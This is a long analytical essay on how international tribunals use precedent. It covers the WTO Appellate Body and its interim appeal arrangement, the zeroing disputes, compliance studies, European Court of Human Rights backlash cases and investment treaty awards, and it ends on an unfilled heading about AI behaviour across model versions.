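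The arrangement does not specify whether the arbitrators must follow the Appellate Body. Its preamble describes consistent interpretation as valuable to the members, and it encourages the ten people in the pool to discuss questions of interpretation with each other, much as the Appellate Body's members used to. But the arbitrators are neither members of the Appellate Body nor below it. Panels were expected to follow its rulings unless they had cogent reasons not to, but that expectation was never addressed to the arbitrators.

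According to Pahis, the MPIA had 26 participants at the end of 2023, counting the EU and its member states as one. The Philippines joined in 2024, and Malaysia, Paraguay and the United Kingdom followed in 2025. This brought the total to 57 of the WTO's 166 members by July 2025, counting the EU and each of its member states separately. The United States and India had not joined.

By then arbitrators had issued two awards under the arrangement. The first, in December 2022, concerned Colombia's anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Colombia had opened its investigation by comparing the export prices with prices in the United Kingdom instead of in the three countries. The panel found that neither the industry's application nor the Colombian authority had explained why this was appropriate. On appeal, Colombia relied on the Anti-Dumping Agreement's rule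 about accepting any permissible interpretation, which the stainless steel panel had also used in 2007.

The Appellate Body had always given that rule very little effect, because it first decided for itself what the text meant and then found that it allowed no other reading. The arbitrators in the Colombian case thought this was the wrong place to start. They asked whether a careful interpreter could have reached the government's reading, even if they would have preferred a different one themselves. Colombia still lost on most points, but the approach was clearly more generous to governments than the Appellate Body's, on a question central to the zeroing dispute.

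Turkey had not joined the MPIA, so it and the EU made a separate agreement to arbitrate an appeal. The case was about a Turkish policy of reimbursing patients for certain medicines only if the manufacturer moved production to Turkey. The parties drew their arbitrators from both former Appellate Body members and the MPIA pool. The arbitrators ruled against Turkey in July 2022. Pahis finds that this award, too, departed from the Appellate Body's precedents in some respects, although former members of that body were eligible to decide the case.

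The second MPIA award, in July 2025, concerned Chinese court orders that barred companies, under threat of heavy daily fines, from suing abroad over patents used in mobile phone networks. The panel had ruled against the EU on its main point. The arbitrators reversed that ruling and held that a WTO member must not frustrate the way other members protect patents in their own territories. Because the issue was largely new, the award provides little evidence of how much deference the arbitrators think they owe to the Appellate Body.

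So far, the arbitrators who now hear appeals have been more willing to depart from the Appellate Body's rulings than many of the panels it once reviewed. This makes some sense, because a panelist avoids trouble by following an established reading, while an appeal arbitrator is chosen to say what the law is. Some of the MPIA's members presumably also hope that a more restrained approach will bring the United States back. The awards are too few to establish a pattern. A clearer test will come when another anti-dumping appeal reaches the pool and three different arbitrators have to choose between the Appellate Body's approach to permissible interpretations and the one in the frozen fries award. The patent case could not test this because the rule on permissible interpretations applies only to anti-dumping.

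## Whether reliance on precedent wins acceptance or provokes resistance

Supporters and critics of precedent make opposite predictions about how governments react to it. Suppose a country has to cut its cheese fee because the tribunal followed the honey ruling. Supporters expect the earlier ruling to make the loss easier to accept. The trade minister can tell parliament that another country already lost its fee under the same rule, so the result looks like law rather than three judges' opinion. Critics point out that the dozen countries may have left "the cost of inspecting" vague on purpose because some would not have signed anything stricter. Each time judges apply the honey ruling to something new, governments lose some of the flexibility they negotiated, and critics expect them eventually to resist.

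Reliance on precedent could win acceptance or provoke resistance depending on how a tribunal uses it. Governments might accept a tribunal that repeats an earlier ruling in a similar case and resent one that stretches the ruling to cover a different problem. To test this, researchers would need to separate the two uses and check what governments did after each.

### Counting extensions at the WTO

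Kucik, Peritz and Puig (2022), in *Legalization and Compliance*, classified how the Appellate Body used precedent in its reports from 1995 to 2015. They found about 1,400 citations of earlier disputes and divided them into 5,576 separate applications of precedent. Coders checked each citation at least twice and decided whether the Appellate Body had followed the earlier reading, narrowed it, distinguished it or extended it. An extension applies an earlier reading of an obligation to a different area of the law. A tribunal that strikes down the cheese fee is following the honey ruling, but it would be extending that ruling if it relied on it to decide what a country may charge for import licenses under another article of the treaty.

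The Appellate Body followed earlier readings 77 percent of the time and extended them about 10 percent of the time. Of the 90 reports that applied precedent, 61 contained at least one extension. One report on American anti-dumping duties applied precedent 43 times, and the coders counted six of these as extensions.

Kucik and colleagues counted a government as complying only if it changed its policy, usually by removing or modifying a trade barrier. The deadline for this fell on average eleven months after the Appellate Body's report, and governments met it after 75 of 158 adverse rulings.

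Governments complied on time less often when the ruling extended precedent. The main model predicts a 51 percent chance of on-time compliance for a ruling with no extensions and 23 percent for one with about seven. These estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 41 to 62 percent and 3 to 43 percent. A logistic model, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, gives a smaller drop, from 49 to 29 percent. Among governments that eventually complied, the predicted delay rose from 181 to 612 days.

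The study does not support the more hopeful prediction that governments comply more often when the Appellate Body follows precedent more. The estimated effect was negative, though not statistically significant. But all the reports came from a tribunal that usually followed its earlier rulings, so the data cannot show how governments would have treated one that ignored them. Kucik and colleagues' conclusion that extensions have a distinctive effect is less certain, because a significant result for extensions and an insignificant one for following precedent do not establish that the two effects differ.

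### Whether harder cases explain the result

In difficult disputes, judges might rely more on precedent, and their rulings might also be harder to comply with. If a complaint challenges a dozen parts of a customs law, the judges have more opportunities to extend earlier rulings, and parliament has more to amend. The study counts extensions instead of measuring their share of each report, so long and complicated reports will tend to score higher.

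Kucik and colleagues tested several versions of this explanation. Their result held after they controlled for whether a dispute concerned anti-dumping, whether the government had to change legislation, how many other governments took part, how often the Appellate Body had already ruled on the issues, and differences between governments and over time. Extensions were no more common in contentious fields such as anti-dumping than elsewhere, and earlier research had found that governments comply more often when more trade is at stake. Disappointment at losing cannot explain the pattern either, since defending governments lose about 90 percent of cases but comply on time in about half.

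Appeals could also bias the results, because the Appellate Body can extend precedent only in cases that someone appeals, and governments may appeal the rulings they least want to obey. The study therefore uses a Heckman model, which first estimates how likely each dispute was to reach an appeal and then adjusts the estimate of compliance. The model needs a factor that affects appeals but is otherwise unrelated to compliance. One factor the study used was how often governments had appealed earlier decisions by the same panel chair. The result held again, but this factor is not ideal, because chairs with many appealed decisions may simply get the hardest disputes.

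None of these controls directly measures how much a government had to change. The correlation is probably real, but the complexity of the disputes could account for part of it. A government's attitude to precedent is also a poor predictor of its compliance. The European Union generally favors precedent but met only 25 percent of its deadlines, while the United States, the most vocal critic, met 48 percent.

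The study's main illustration is the 2008 stainless steel case. The United States missed its April 2009 deadline and reached only a partial settlement, in April 2013. The American Iron and Steel Institute urged the Department of Commerce to keep zeroing, arguing that new obligations should come from negotiations. Kucik and colleagues say that the Appellate Body left the legality of zeroing unclear in an earlier lumber case, then extended that ruling in 2008. But the Appellate Body had already ruled against zeroing in both investigations and reviews, so in 2008 it was mostly repeating itself. The case is better evidence that a government will resist a rule it has always thought wrong, however often judges repeat it.

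Governments also ask for extensions of precedent. IELP Blog's *New Paper on "The Extension of Legal Precedent"* points out that lawyers trying to win a case search past reports widely for helpful reasoning, and so propose extensions that the judges might never have thought of. A government may therefore object to an extension as a respondent and request one as a complainant. The post also suggests that no one could draft a workable ban on extensions, because the parties would argue about whether the earlier case involved the same area of law.

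### Revising rulings without saying so

A tribunal can move away from its own rulings when governments resist them. In *Do International Dispute Bodies Overreach?*, Kucik and Puig (2022) examined more than 5,000 applications of precedent and found that the Appellate Body was much more likely to move away from a ruling that had failed to bring about compliance. A body concerned mainly with coherence would be expected to keep to its rulings whatever governments did.

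Kucik, Peritz and Puig (2025), in *Rewriting Precedent*, used data and case studies to show how the Appellate Body modified its interpretations to encourage compliance. They argue that this can work, but that it happens in small steps and may come too late to prevent a backlash. The Appellate Body could not adapt in every dispute without giving up the consistency it was trying to protect. But *The Appellate Body’s Judicial Pathway* (2023) warns that judges who put change ahead of their authority may also provoke a backlash.

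These findings seem to conflict with the fact that the Appellate Body never entirely overruled one of its own decisions. A dispute about Chinese state-owned companies helps explain how both can be true. WTO rules on subsidies cover support from a government or "any public body". In 2011 the Appellate Body held that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. This made it harder for the United States to impose duties on Chinese goods whose makers had bought cheap materials from state-owned suppliers. Miranda and Sánchez Miranda (2023), in *Chronicle of a crisis foretold*, describe how the Appellate Body later kept the definition but tried to relax it when applying it to particular companies, which they call "furtive backtracking". In 2019 one of its members wrote separately that the definition had been a mistake from the start and that the later additions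 had caused confusion.

After a retreat like this, a government that has complained about a rule for years cannot tell whether it has won, and panels do not know how much of the old rule to apply. An open reversal would have been clearer, but, as Crowley and Howse suggested about zeroing, it would also have looked like giving in to political pressure.

### Why the United States blocked appointments

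Miranda and Sánchez Miranda argue that the Appellate Body made occasional serious mistakes, as any court does, but that its strict approach to precedent left it unable to correct them. They examine five rulings on trade remedies, the duties and other measures that countries use against dumped, subsidized or surging imports. They think the popular explanation for the end of the Appellate Body, that the United States was punishing it for the zeroing rulings, is too simple.

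One example is a 2011 dispute over European duties on Chinese screws and bolts. When China joined the WTO, it accepted that other countries could use a third country's prices to calculate its dumping margins. The Appellate Body remarked that this permission would expire in 2016, although it did not need to say so to decide the appeal. Such a remark alarms a government much more if later panels have to follow it, but they might not have followed this one. China brought a case on the point, and press reports in 2019 indicated that the panel's draft report was highly unfavorable to China. China then had the case suspended.

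Miranda and Sánchez Miranda also compare the Appellate Body with national courts. The US Supreme Court can overrule a precedent that has proved unworkable or was badly reasoned. In Mexico, an interpretation usually becomes binding only after five consecutive decisions, or when eight of the eleven Supreme Court justices support it, and obiter dicta never bind. At the WTO, a single report was enough to set a precedent, and the test of cogent reasons offered no clear way to correct a mistake in it. In a 2019 paper to WTO members, Honduras raised the idea of requiring repeated decisions.

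This account convincingly explains why precedent made American complaints worse, but it does not show that the United States would have allowed appointments if the Appellate Body had treated precedent more loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* lists seven American grievances, including precedent. Others concerned former members who stayed on to finish cases and the Appellate Body's practice of reviewing facts as well as law. In 2016, before the general blockade, the Obama administration refused to support a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, mainly because it thought his reports discussed issues that the disputes did not raise. The United States also rejected the Walker draft of 2019, even though the draft stated that WTO disputes do not create precedent.

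US resistance continued under the Biden administration, which kept blocking the selection of new WTO Appellate Body members. Law360 reports that the United States has now done so a hundred times (*US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). In *Extending Trade Law Precedent*, Kucik and Puig (2023) doubt that defining the value of precedent more clearly would overcome the general mistrust.

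Precedent was probably a contributing cause because it magnified other complaints. A report that is wrong or goes beyond the dispute does limited damage if later panels can ignore it. The WTO's appointment rules also made American resistance unusually destructive. Members appoint the Appellate Body by consensus, so one government could shut it down. The European Union missed more of its deadlines than the United States did, yet it defended the Appellate Body and later helped set up the interim appeal arrangement. With majority voting, the same American objections might have led to years of complaints and some late compliance while appeals continued.

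### The ministerial conference of March 2026

WTO ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 and made no decision on dispute settlement. According to the conference chair's summary, reprinted in *MC14 Reactions* (2026), the chair of the Dispute Settlement Body gave them an update and described reform as a priority, to resume "when conditions are ripe and all are ready to engage".

The draft declaration on WTO reform that Kanth (2026) published in *Trade* acknowledges that the dispute system needs reform and says that consultations should continue, but it does not mention precedent or the Appellate Body. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that the ministers did not adopt the draft and that the conference closed without an overall declaration. They did adopt decisions on small economies, fisheries subsidies, and the treatment of developing countries under the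 rules on food safety and product standards.

In 2022, WTO members set themselves a 2024 deadline to restore a working dispute system, and they missed it. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) finds that their positions have moved closer only on helping developing countries use the system, with no reported movement on any part of dispute settlement reform since December 2024. It describes delegates in September 2026 as going "back to school" on the subject.

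By 2026 the disagreement had also spread well beyond the judges. Kanth reports that the draft accommodated an American demand to discuss changing the most-favored-nation principle, under which a WTO member must generally give all other members the best terms it gives to any of them. Agreement on how much weight past reports should carry would not resolve this wider disagreement about the purpose of the trading system.

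### Restraint at the European Court of Human Rights

No single government can stop appointments to the European Court of Human Rights, because the Parliamentary Assembly elects the judges. Governments that dislike the Court's rulings can delay compliance, threaten to leave the Convention or ask the Court to change its approach. The British dispute over prisoners' voting rights began with delay and ended in a compromise.

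In *Hirst v. the United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), the Grand Chamber held that Britain could not automatically take the vote away from every convicted prisoner. The ruling infuriated politicians, and in 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban. The following year, in *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 3)*, the British government intervened to ask the Grand Chamber to reconsider *Hirst*. The Court refused and confirmed the principle, but it upheld an Italian law that disenfranchised people sentenced to three years or more, in some cases permanently. The one dissenting judge complained that *Hirst* had lost its force as a precedent. Britain eventually offered the vote to a small number of prisoners on temporary release, and in 2018 the committee of governments that supervises compliance accepted this and closed the case.

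*Goodwin*, the 2002 judgment on transsexual people, followed a series of warnings and soon led Parliament to change the law. *Hirst* followed no comparable series, took thirteen years to resolve and left the ban on prisoners voting largely in place. Helfer and Slaughter could reasonably cite this contrast as evidence that moving gradually wins cooperation. But by 2002 few British politicians wanted to fight legal recognition, while votes for prisoners were unpopular with both main parties, so the two cases cannot show whether the warnings or the politics mattered more.

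The Appellate Body also moved against zeroing case by case, but American resistance grew as it did so, which is harder for supporters of gradual judging to explain. The Court in *Goodwin* was following reforms that many governments had already made at home, whereas the Appellate Body was taking away a method that the United States had defended in the original negotiations and wanted to keep. Small steps may help a government that is already willing to move, but they did little to persuade the United States.

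Helfer and Voeten, in *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe?* (2020), looked for a wider pattern of retreat like the one in *Scoppola*. They could not count reversals, because the Court had never openly overruled an earlier judgment in a government's favor. Instead, they searched the separate opinions in Grand Chamber judgments from 1998 to 2018 for accusations that the majority had quietly cut back earlier case law to help a government. These accusations became significantly more common in the second half of the period.

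Judges know their court's case law well and can notice changes that the majority would prefer not to draw attention to, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate when they lose a vote. Alec Stone Sweet, Wayne Sandholtz and Mads Andenas similarly argued in a reply that dissents are an unreliable guide to what the majority did. The growth of the case law could also explain some of the increase, because each new judgment expanding a right gives later judges something else to narrow.

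*Backlash and Judicial Restraint* (Stiansen and Voeten, 2020) finds that the Court became more restrained in its rulings against established democracies than in those against other states. Criticism had come increasingly from established democracies such as the United Kingdom, which used a 2012 conference in Brighton to press for more deference to national authorities. The finding is what one would expect if political pressure worked, and it is stronger evidence than the dissents because it does not depend on losing judges' opinions.

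Several explanations remain possible. The judges might have become more cautious in order to protect the Court, or governments might have nominated more cautious candidates. National courts in these countries might also have become better at applying the Convention, which would justify ruling against them less often. The Court says that it defers more to authorities that have examined a question carefully, so this restraint could be a consistent application of its precedents.

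### The letter from nine governments

Criticism of the Court continued despite its restraint. In May 2025, the leaders of Italy, Denmark, Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland published an open letter asking whether the Court's migration rulings had in some cases extended the Convention too far beyond its original intentions. They wanted more freedom to expel foreigners who commit crimes, and to respond when hostile states send migrants across their borders. Their complaint is close to the one Kucik and colleagues studied at the WTO, since the governments objected to how judges had applied an old text to new situations.

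Alain Berset, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, replied that debate was healthy but that governments should not put political pressure on the Court. The criticism still spread, and in December 2025, 27 of the Council's 46 member states backed a joint statement calling for a different balance in migration cases. All 46 agreed to work on a political declaration about migration and the Convention.

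Italy, which had led the letter with Denmark, won an important migration case in *S.S. and Others v. Italy*, but the judges had decided it before the letter appeared. They adopted the decision rejecting the case on 20 May 2025, two days before the letter, and the Court announced it in June, three weeks after the letter. The applicants had been on a sinking dinghy in the Mediterranean in 2017. Italy's rescue center alerted nearby ships, and a Libyan patrol boat took some of the survivors back to Libya. In *Hirsi Jamaa v. Italy* (2012), the Court had ruled against Italy for returning migrants to Libya on its own ships. The Court distinguished *Hirsi* because this time Italy did not control the Libyan crew or the waters where the rescue took place.

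The Court's cases on people turned back at the Belarusian border bear more directly on the letter. In February 2025 the Grand Chamber heard such cases against Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all signed the letter three months later. A ruling for the governments would still be hard to attribute to the letter, because the judges could reach it by extending precedent. In *N.D. and N.T. v. Spain* (2020), the Grand Chamber had already allowed Spain to send back two men who climbed a border fence with a large group, although they could have applied to enter legally.

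## Whether a ruling still applies after the law or the disputed measure has changed

Instead of attacking the court, a government that loses a case can replace the measure that the judges ruled on, or work with the other parties to the treaty to change the law that the judges applied. After the honey ruling, the importing country might repeal its inspection fee and a month later introduce a "food safety charge" that also pays for the laboratory. Or the dozen countries might rewrite their treaty so that fees may cover "the cost of inspecting and testing".

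If the honey ruling already covers the new charge, the importing country is still in breach and the exporting country can demand compliance. Otherwise, the exporting country must bring a new case, in which the honey ruling is only a precedent. It would probably win, but its exporters would keep paying the charge for a few more years.

### Chile's price bands

Chile changed its law in the middle of a WTO case about its price band system, which protected farmers from swings in the world prices of products such as wheat and vegetable oil. Each year, officials took five years of monthly prices, dropped the highest and lowest quarters, and used the highest and lowest remaining prices, plus import costs, as the top and bottom of a band. Importers paid the difference on top of the ordinary tariff when the current price fell below the band, and got a rebate when it rose above. Argentina complained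 that WTO farm rules prohibited the system, and that the total duty sometimes exceeded the 31.5 percent ceiling Chile had promised. In November 2001, after the panel had begun its work, Chile passed a law capping the total duty at 31.5 percent.

In *Chile* (2002), the WTO Appellate Body decided that Argentina's case covered Chile's amended system as well as the original version the panel had ruled on, because Chile had amended it "without changing its essence". Argentina's complaint had mentioned amendments, and the new law only added a paragraph to the old one. A ruling on a version no longer in force would also have done little to settle the dispute. The Appellate Body added that a complaining government should not have to keep rewriting its arguments to hit a "moving target".

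No one argued strongly against treating the amended system as a continuation of the original. Chile itself described the system as amended, and Argentina said it was still the same measure. The United States, a third party, argued that a variable levy does not become an ordinary tariff just because a government caps it, which also favored continuity.

The judges did not say how to identify a measure's essence. This mattered because whether the system was essentially the same depended on which of Argentina's complaints one considered. The cap dealt with the complaint about the 31.5 percent ceiling, provided that customs officers respected it, but not with the complaint that the duty rose whenever world prices fell. Chile lost on the farm rules and revised the system, and Argentina challenged the revision. Chile lost again, and WTO members adopted the reports from this second round in May 2007,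 according to USTR's *Price Band System and Safeguard Measures Relating to Certain Agricultural Products*.

### One duty and three annual reviews

Chile had to pass a law to change its measure, but American anti-dumping duties routinely change every year. An importer pays a deposit when the goods arrive. Once a year, the companies concerned can ask the Department of Commerce to review the previous year's imports. The review sets the final duty on those imports and a new deposit rate for future ones.

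Prusa and Vermulst reproduce part of a list of reviews in which the European Communities alleged that Commerce had used zeroing, the practice of counting sales above normal value as zero. The list includes three successive reviews of pasta from an Italian exporter recorded as Corticella/Combattenti:

| Imports reviewed | Results published | Margin of dumping |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 to June 2003 | 9 February 2005 | 4% |
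| July 2003 to June 2004 | 29 November 2005 | 3.41% |
| July 2004 to June 2005 | 14 February 2007 | 1.95% |

If the European Communities had filed a complaint about the 4 percent margin on the day Commerce published it, a ruling would have come in 2007 at the earliest, around the time of the review that set the margin at 1.95 percent. A WTO dispute took more than two years, but the next review replaced the deposit rate based on the 4 percent margin in less than ten months. When the ruling came, the United States could have said that it no longer charged that rate and had nothing to correct. If the European Communities had challenged the 1.95 percent margin instead, another review would probably have replaced that margin before a ruling too. The European Communities could have won every case while importers kept paying duties inflated by zeroing.

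The United States accepted that a ruling against zeroing bound it as a party to the dispute, but only for the determinations named in the complaint. Each new review therefore needed a new complaint, a pattern Prusa and Vermulst call a game of "cat and mouse". Precedent alone could not end it, because the Appellate Body was already ruling against zeroing in every appeal.

### Whether later reviews are closely enough connected

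The European Communities faced this problem after it won a case against American zeroing in 2006. The ruling covered 15 original investigations and 16 annual reviews. The United States recalculated the margins from the investigations without zeroing, except where it had already revoked the duty. It did nothing about the 16 reviews, arguing that later reviews had replaced all but one of their deposit rates. The European Communities then challenged 56 later determinations under the WTO's compliance procedure, which decides whether a losing government has done enough to comply.

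The European Communities argued first that the later reviews were amendments of the measures in the original case, as Chile's cap had been. The United States denied this, noting that each review covered different imports in a different period. In May 2009 the WTO Appellate Body agreed with the United States. It applied the test from the Chilean case and found that each review was a separate determination, not a modification of the one before. The European Communities had weakened its argument by listing successive reviews as separate cases in its original complaint.

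The European Communities had more success with a test the Appellate Body had developed in an earlier dispute over Canadian lumber. The test allows a compliance panel to examine a measure that is closely enough connected to the ruling and to the losing government's official steps to comply, even if that government says the measure has nothing to do with compliance. To decide, the panel looks at the measure's nature, effects and timing. The Appellate Body reasoned that a government could otherwise comply through one measure and undo its compliance through another.

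The compliance panel had accepted only 14 of the 56 determinations, excluding all those the United States made before WTO members adopted the ruling in May 2006. The United States, however, was relying on some of those earlier reviews as its reason for doing nothing. The Appellate Body held that the date could not be decisive and added five decisions from before the ruling. These had extended duties on ball bearings and other products, which let Commerce keep charging duties with zeroing after the April 2007 compliance deadline. But if Commerce had since recalculated a deposit rate without zeroing, the earlier review that set the old rate generally no longer had the necessary connection.

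In its own appeal, the United States objected that the panel had overreached on two reviews, of hot-rolled steel from the Netherlands and steel wire rod from Sweden. Commerce had recalculated the original dumping margins without zeroing, found that they no longer justified any duty, and revoked both duties from 23 April 2007. It then used zeroing to finish its reviews of imports from 2004 and 2005, and sent importers the final bills. The United States argued that the 2006 ruling on these products concerned only zeroing in investigations, which compare averages with averages, whereas reviews compare an average with individual sales. It also argued that the reviews set no future deposit rate and so could not undermine its compliance.

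Two of the three Appellate Body members rejected the United States' argument. In both kinds of calculation, Commerce had treated negative results as zero, and it had issued the bills after the deadline. The third member agreed with the United States and would have applied the test with "some circumspection". In this member's view, the bills came late only because the American system always calculates final duties long after the goods arrive, and the duties themselves had ended.

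The majority and the dissent disagreed about whether the ruling concerned the original duty or the method used to calculate it. The dissent seems right that the United States had done what the ruling on the two investigations required. But the majority's answer is easier to defend from the importers' point of view, since in mid-2007 they received a bill calculated by a method that the WTO had condemned a year earlier.

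### Repeated conduct as a measure

Under the close connection test, the European Communities still had to win one case and then start a compliance dispute. In a separate case, *US – Continued Zeroing*, it tried to challenge future reviews from the start. It complained about 52 individual determinations and about the continued use of zeroing under 18 anti-dumping orders, each of which keeps a duty in force on a particular product from a particular country.

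Governments bringing WTO complaints had usually challenged a rule either "as such", meaning in general, or "as applied" on a particular occasion. The complaint about the 18 orders did neither. USTR argued, and the panel agreed, that the WTO could not rule on determinations that Commerce had not yet made. The treaty requires a complaint to identify "the specific measures at issue", and the governments must first consult about those measures, which they can hardly do before a decision has been made.

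In February 2009 the WTO Appellate Body reversed the panel, reasoning that a government's ongoing conduct can be a measure even if the government has written no general rule. The European Communities could therefore challenge the conduct as a whole. The Appellate Body saw nothing unusual in the ruling's effect on future reviews, because a successful challenge to a law "as such" also affects the future.

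The Appellate Body concluded that zeroing was likely to continue under only four of the 18 orders, where the record showed it in a string of successive determinations. For six orders, the record showed zeroing only once, and for the other eight, the evidence was incomplete or inconclusive. The European Communities therefore won the argument about ongoing conduct but failed to prove such conduct under the other 14 orders.

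This caution partly answers the American objection, since the judges did not simply assume what Commerce would do next. But the result was odd, because the United States openly maintained that it was entitled to use zeroing in reviews, so nobody had much doubt about the next review under the other 14 orders. Governments also depend on exporters and Commerce for the calculations. In the same case, USTR argued that the European Communities had not proved zeroing in seven individual reviews, partly because it had not shown that the documents it relied on came from Commerce.

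Brazil used the new kind of complaint in its case over orange juice. According to a study on the website of Japan's trade ministry, METI (2012), the United States again objected that "continued zeroing" was neither a specific measure nor a final action of the kind governments can challenge under the Anti-Dumping Agreement, but the panel ruled for Brazil. The United States also tried to exclude the second annual review of orange juice because Brazil's first request for consultations had not named it. The panel refused, partly because that review belonged to the same proceeding on the same product and so was not legally separate from what the governments had discussed. In 2009, however, the Appellate Body had found that successive reviews were separate measures. Both findings are reasonable, because the orange juice panel was deciding whether the United States had fair notice of the complaint,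 while the Appellate Body was deciding what an earlier ruling covered.

None of these tests ended the zeroing dispute by itself. *Yet Another Nail in the Coffin of Zeroing* describes an American strategy of complying as narrowly as possible, which lasted until the United States reached agreements with the European Union and Japan in February 2012.

### Reading new treaties through old awards

In the zeroing cases, the measures changed while the Anti-Dumping Agreement stayed the same, but in investment law governments have rewritten the treaties. Early investment treaties were short and vague. Many later ones define "fair and equitable treatment" more closely and contain exceptions for matters such as health and the environment. An award under an old treaty may therefore be a poor guide to interpreting a new one.

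In *Changing treaties, changing jurisprudence?*, Alschner investigated whether tribunals notice differences between treaties. He counted how often each word appears in more than 1,700 treaties and used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the main dimension along which they vary. It ran from short, simple treaties to long, detailed ones. He then linked these scores to a citation network of investment awards up to November 2016 to identify the kind of treaty each citing and cited award was made under.

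Awards under the most detailed treaties made about a fifth of all the citations, and a quarter of those went to awards under the simplest treaties. The average hides a large difference between NAFTA and other detailed treaties:

| Awards made under | Citing awards under detailed treaties | Under intermediate treaties | Under simple treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAFTA | 73% | 12% | 15% |
| US–Central America–Dominican Republic trade agreement | 48% | 21% | 32% |
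| Canada–Ecuador treaty | 22% | 31% | 47% |
| Canada–Venezuela treaty | 15% | 21% | 64% |

Across the network, about 44 percent of citations went to awards under simple treaties. Tribunals under the Canada–Ecuador treaty cited such awards at almost the same rate, roughly as one would expect if they had paid no attention to wording. Tribunals under the Canada–Venezuela treaty cited them even more. Few disputes had yet arisen under detailed treaties, but both groups of tribunals could have cited NAFTA awards, which interpret fairly similar text.

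NAFTA tribunals mostly cited each other, but 77 percent of the citations to NAFTA awards came from cases under other treaties. If the treaty texts are too different for NAFTA tribunals to learn from other awards, other tribunals should be equally wary of NAFTA awards. Alschner suggests that lawyers cite NAFTA awards partly because they were among the first modern investment awards and became classics.

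The method cannot show how many of these citations were mistakes, because two treaties can differ almost everywhere and still share the one clause in dispute. Alschner's network, like Punyakumpol's, does not separate approving citations from critical ones, and it includes passages that only summarize a party's argument. Alschner therefore examined two awards more closely.

In *Gold Reserve v. Venezuela* (2014), a Canadian mining company won $713 million after Venezuela revoked its permits. The treaty tied fair and equitable treatment to "the principles of international law", as NAFTA does. The tribunal largely ignored the NAFTA awards on similar wording and relied heavily on *Saluka v. Czech Republic*, an award under a 1991 Dutch treaty with no such link. It also wrote that protecting the environment did not exempt a state from its commitments to investors, although an annex to the treaty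 allowed certain measures to protect the environment. Venezuela's lawyers share the blame, because they defended the revocation partly on environmental grounds but apparently never mentioned the annex.

Alschner's other example is less convincing. *Railroad Development Corporation v. Guatemala* (2012) arose under the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. An annex to that agreement directs tribunals to find the customary standard of treatment in the general practice of states. The tribunal instead adopted a NAFTA award's summary of the standard, although the United States had warned against relying on awards under differently worded treaties. The tribunal should have checked the summary against state practice. But NAFTA's clause is closely related, and consulting a careful summary of the same customary law does not obviously defy the treaty.

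Tribunals can decline to follow earlier rulings that applied differently worded treaties. In *Glamis Gold v. United States*, a NAFTA tribunal refused to rely on awards that had applied a standard of fair treatment independent of customary international law, because NAFTA guarantees only the minimum treatment that customary law requires.

### Like cases and different texts

The usual argument for following earlier awards is that tribunals should treat like cases alike. Suppose two countries each cancel a mining permit to protect a forest, and the companies bring the same complaint, but only one of the two treaties has an exception for conservation. If one company wins and the other loses, the results look inconsistent, but the governments that negotiated the exception get what they agreed to. A tribunal that made the results match would have to ignore one of the treaties to treat the companies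 equally.

In a later chapter, *Ensuring Correctness or Promoting Consistency?* (2022), Alschner concludes that tribunals put consistency ahead of correctness, while governments want the opposite. He suggests that governments explicitly decide which comes first when they design new investment tribunals. The citations show that tribunals often overlook differences between treaties, but they are weaker evidence that tribunals prefer consistency, since arbitrators may simply be using the awards that lawyers cite to them.

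New wording does not always change the rule. Suppose the rewritten trade treaty allows fees for "the cost of inspecting, including laboratory tests". A country that charges a laboratory fee under a different treaty with the old wording could argue that the new words only spell out what "inspecting" always meant. If so, the honey ruling was wrong from the start. An exporter could reply that nobody adds words to a treaty unless they change something. Comparing the two texts will not show who is right, so the tribunal would need records of the negotiations or a statement from the governments.

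The same words can also mean different things in different treaties, as Schreuer and Weiniger argue. For example, the WTO's agreement on technical regulations has no general list of exceptions, so the Appellate Body allowed for legitimate regulation in its test for discrimination under that agreement. A panel later applied this test to palm oil biofuel. In a 2014 dispute over seal products, the Appellate Body declined to apply the same test under the GATT, where a separate article already contains the exceptions.

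### Four tests and where they go wrong

These cases suggest four ways to decide whether a ruling carries over, each of which requires different evidence.

| Test | What the tribunal compares | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same essence | A measure before and after an amendment | Both versions of the law and how officials apply them |
| Close connection | A later measure with the ruling and the official steps to comply | The subject, effects and dates of each measure |
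| Repeated conduct | Successive decisions under one order | The calculations behind several decisions in a row |
| Same wording | The texts of two treaties | The clause, its exceptions and annexes, and any record of the negotiations |

The same essence test gives the wrong answer when a tribunal describes the measure too broadly or too narrowly. If it treats Chile's measure as a price band, it may miss a real improvement such as the cap. If it treats an American review as the duty on one year's pasta, every review is new, even when Commerce repeats the same calculation. It is better to ask whether the feature ruled against in the first case is still there. The WTO Appellate Body came close to this in 2009, when it wrote that compliance panels should focus on zeroing itself and not on the type of comparison. On that approach, the honey ruling would cover the "food safety charge", because the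 charge still pays for the laboratory. But the reason for objecting to a feature can also disappear. If the country began to test every shipment of honey for a newly discovered toxin, the laboratory might become part of the inspection.

The close connection test can be too broad, as it arguably was for the Dutch and Swedish steel, where the government had ended the duty and was only settling what was owed on past imports. It can also be too narrow, because it would not cover a new duty on a product outside the original case, even if Commerce used zeroing again and the legal question were identical. The exporters would have to file a new complaint and rely on precedent.

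A test of repeated conduct cannot address the first repetition, because no pattern exists yet. It can also mislead when a government is about to change its practice. In early 2007, the US Department of Commerce's long record of zeroing in original investigations would have suggested that it would continue, but it stopped that February.

The same-wording test is the hardest to apply mechanically, as the seal dispute shows. If tribunals demanded a close match between whole treaties, they would discard useful awards on clauses that had not changed. Many would also have no earlier award under their own treaty to rely on instead, since about a quarter of the investment disputes in Alschner's data arose under treaties that had never produced a dispute before.

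## How rulings on AI behaviour could stay consistent across model versions

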